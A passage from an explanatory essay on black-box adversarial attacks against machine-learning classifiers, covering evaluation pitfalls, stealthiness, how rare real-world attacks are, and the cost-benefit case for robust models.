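Suya and colleagues sort black-box attacks by whether the attacker can query the target, how much each answer reveals, how closely the attacker's data resemble the target's training data, and how much data the attacker has. Their survey found no published attack for half of the 24 combinations. The gaps include every case in which the attacker has plenty of data that only partly resembles the target's, or doesn't resemble it at all. Suya and colleagues consider this perhaps the most realistic case, since downloading millions of photographs is much easier than getting access to a firm's private training set. Even the attacker with 1% of CIFAR-10 had pictures that closely resembled the target's training data.

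Small changes to a test can reverse which attack looks best:

- **Surrogates.** An attack called ODS-RGF seemed better than Square Attack because it needed 1,242 queries on average instead of 2,317. But ODS-RGF had four surrogates to help it. When Suya and colleagues let Square Attack start from pictures prepared on the same surrogates, it needed only 117.
- **Output detail.** With 10,000 queries per picture, the best label-only attack succeeded about 20% of the time in a setting where attacks that saw every score almost always succeeded.
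- **Computing time.** Researchers often stop a transfer attack after a fixed number of steps, such as 40. One attack rose from under 20% success to nearly 80% when it ran for longer. It had looked slightly worse than a slower rival over the same number of steps, but did better when both had the same amount of time.
- **Difficulty.** Many attacks succeed nearly every time against ordinary models with a generous budget. Against one adversarially trained model, the best and worst attacks were about 30 points apart.

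An attacker also can't easily tell when to stop. The attacks fooled the surrogates almost immediately but kept getting better at fooling the target long afterwards. An evaluation that stops an attack as soon as it fools the surrogate will make the defence look stronger than it is.

These experiments rank attacks rather than defences, but a defence's score is only as informative as the attack used to test it. A poorly tuned attack makes the defence look stronger than it is, while giving the attacker the whole training set may make the test harder than any real attack the defence will face.

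### Would anyone notice?

Real attackers may also have to get past people, image compression and automatic filters. In *How stealthy is stealthy?*, Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) measured how well query attacks that use confidence scores get past all three. They asked 127 people to rate how altered each picture looked, from 0 (not altered) to 3 (very visibly altered). The altered pictures had a perturbation budget of 0.05, or about 13/255.

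The other two tests used twice that budget. In one, the researchers compressed each picture as a JPEG and counted how often the model's confidence in the wrong answer fell by less than 0.05. In the other, they trained a simple detector to recognise the patterns each attack leaves in a picture's fine detail.

| Attack | Ratings of 0 or 1 | Almost unaffected by JPEG | Caught by the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
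| SimBA-DCT | 82% | 1% | 47% |
| SimBA | 27% | 2% | 26% |
| Square Attack | 9% | 15% | 91% |

None of the three did well on every test. SimBA-DCT's pictures looked nearly normal to people, but compression weakened almost all of them. Square Attack survived compression more often, but it was easy to detect, and more than half of the participants rated its pictures as very visibly altered. Square Attack was also the most successful black-box attack on the adversarially trained models in the table above. Those tests used less than a third of the budget, so the changes would have been harder to see, but raising the budget to beat a robust model makes the attack easier to spot.

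The study probably overstates how often people would notice alterations in everyday life, because it asked participants to look for them. Participants who had never heard of adversarial examples rated all the pictures higher, including unaltered ones. The compression and detection tests used only photographs of cats altered to pass as dogs, and the detector was trained on the same attacks it was tested on. Panebianco and colleagues also designed an attack that withstood compression much better than the other three, so these weaknesses can be overcome.

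Visibility doesn't matter at all when nobody looks at the input, as with the malware in the Gmail case.

### What real attackers seem to do

*"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) makes the best-known case that laboratory attacks are rare in practice. elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) report in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* that Apruzzese's team could not identify anyone who had computed gradients to carry out a real attack. Suya and colleagues cite the same paper to support the claim that attackers prefer cheap, effective methods that are easy to automate. Attackers care about total effort, which the number of queries or steps measures poorly.

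Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, reviewed eight supposedly real-world attacks, drawn mainly from a public catalogue kept by MITRE, a US research organisation. They found that the examples often did not involve a malicious attack on a working system.

In one case, researchers took apart a Cylance antivirus product and found a list of harmless programs that it used to avoid false alarms. They copied text from that list into malicious files, and the product classified the files as harmless. In another, a facial recognition company had left its code and training data on a badly configured server. An attacker could have used them to compute white-box attacks, but only because basic security had already failed. In a third, an academic experiment confused face recognition with a printed patch worn on a hat. The patch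 worked much less well on other models, and wearing it is likely to attract attention.

Attackers with deep access often have easier options. Someone who can secretly alter a hospital's scans to change a diagnosis could probably just alter the patient's record. Malware authors can buy tools that disguise their programs from antivirus software.

Attacks can be much harder in network intrusion detection than in image classification. An intrusion detection system watches network traffic and alerts its owner to possible break-ins. elShehaby and Matrawy describe several obstacles to attacking one. Outsiders don't normally see the alerts, so they can't run a query attack. The model's inputs are numbers calculated from the traffic, such as the length of the longest packet. A gradient attack may require changing one of these numbers, and the attacker then has to find real packets that produce the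 change and still do harm. Changing one packet may also alter several of the numbers.

The models also change over time, because their owners have to retrain them as normal traffic changes. In elShehaby and Matrawy's experiments, regular retraining on recent data made gradient-based attacks less effective, even without adversarial training. Their paper is a draft released for comments, and they don't conclude that attacks are impossible. An attacker with similar traffic data could still train a surrogate and use it for a transfer attack without querying the target model.

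### Is a robust model worth its cost?

Raff and colleagues turn the rarity of attacks into an argument about money. Let A be the accuracy of an ordinary model, z the accuracy lost by making it robust, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, and that the robust model does as well on attacks as on anything else. If all errors cost the same, the two models break even when

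z = A × p.

If a model has 95% accuracy and 1% of inputs are attacks, the largest accuracy loss worth accepting is 0.95 points. The robust model is therefore worth having only if its accuracy is at least 94.05%. In the Gmail case, one version of adversarial training lowered accuracy from 99% to 97%. By this formula, about 2% of all files would have to be attacked to justify that loss.

Errors rarely all do the same harm, however. A bank may recover a loan it approved by mistake, but not if a fraudster has moved the money abroad. Suppose that the ordinary model is 95% accurate, making it robust lowers its accuracy by two points, and one input in 10,000 is an attack. The two models then do equal harm overall if a successful attack is about 215 times as harmful as an ordinary error. That ratio would be absurd for a photo album but quite possible for a bank or a malware filter.

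The robust model also costs more to build. D is that extra cost divided by the number of predictions the model will make. If all errors cost the same, each error must cost at least D / (A × p − z) to justify the expense. When z is larger than A × p, the robust model never recovers its extra cost.

Raff and colleagues recommend less burdensome measures for most firms. A service can ask for a credit card before giving access, add hand-written rules that are hard to get around, or retrain the model regularly so that old attacks stop working. It can also check a random sample of its predictions by hand. These measures still inconvenience customers and take staff time, but they don't make the model less accurate.

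The paper's title is broader than its conclusions. Raff and colleagues consider it realistic that people with limited knowledge of a model will carry out evasion attacks. They also accept that a robust model can be the best option when someone may have stolen the model, or when customers run it on their own machines and can reverse-engineer it. In the Cylance case, they found few good alternatives to a robust model.

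The formula also treats p as fixed, but p can change as attackers learn what works. A fraudster who finds a reliable way past a filter will use it again and probably share or sell it. A firm may therefore measure a low p today because few people have tried to get past its filter.

### Why a lack of reports proves little

A successful attack looks much like an ordinary mistake because the model simply gives a wrong answer, so people may never investigate it. Raff and colleagues cite research showing that most practitioners are completely unfamiliar with adversarial machine learning, so even someone who did investigate might not recognise an attack. Firms that do recognise one have little reason to announce it.

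If each successful attack had a 1% chance of becoming public, there would still be a 37% chance that none of 100 such attacks had been reported. The absence of reports is good evidence against frequent, spectacular attacks, but weak evidence against occasional quiet ones.

These attacks have also become easier to run. Newer query attacks need far fewer queries, anyone can download good surrogates, and the code for all three large evaluations above has been released. An attacker no longer has to understand gradients to use these attacks.

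If attackers choose the easiest method, they can be expected to switch when another becomes easier or when defenders block the simple tricks. The preference for easy methods therefore explains why gradient attacks have been rare, but it does not guarantee that they will stay rare.

A defender can get better evidence from the random checks that Raff and colleagues recommend. If reviewers who would recognise an attack examine 3,000 randomly chosen inputs and find none, the defender can be 95% confident that attacks make up less than 0.1% of all inputs. That may be enough for a small service to decide against a robust model, but 0.1% of the inputs to Google's systems could still mean hundreds of millions of attacks a week.
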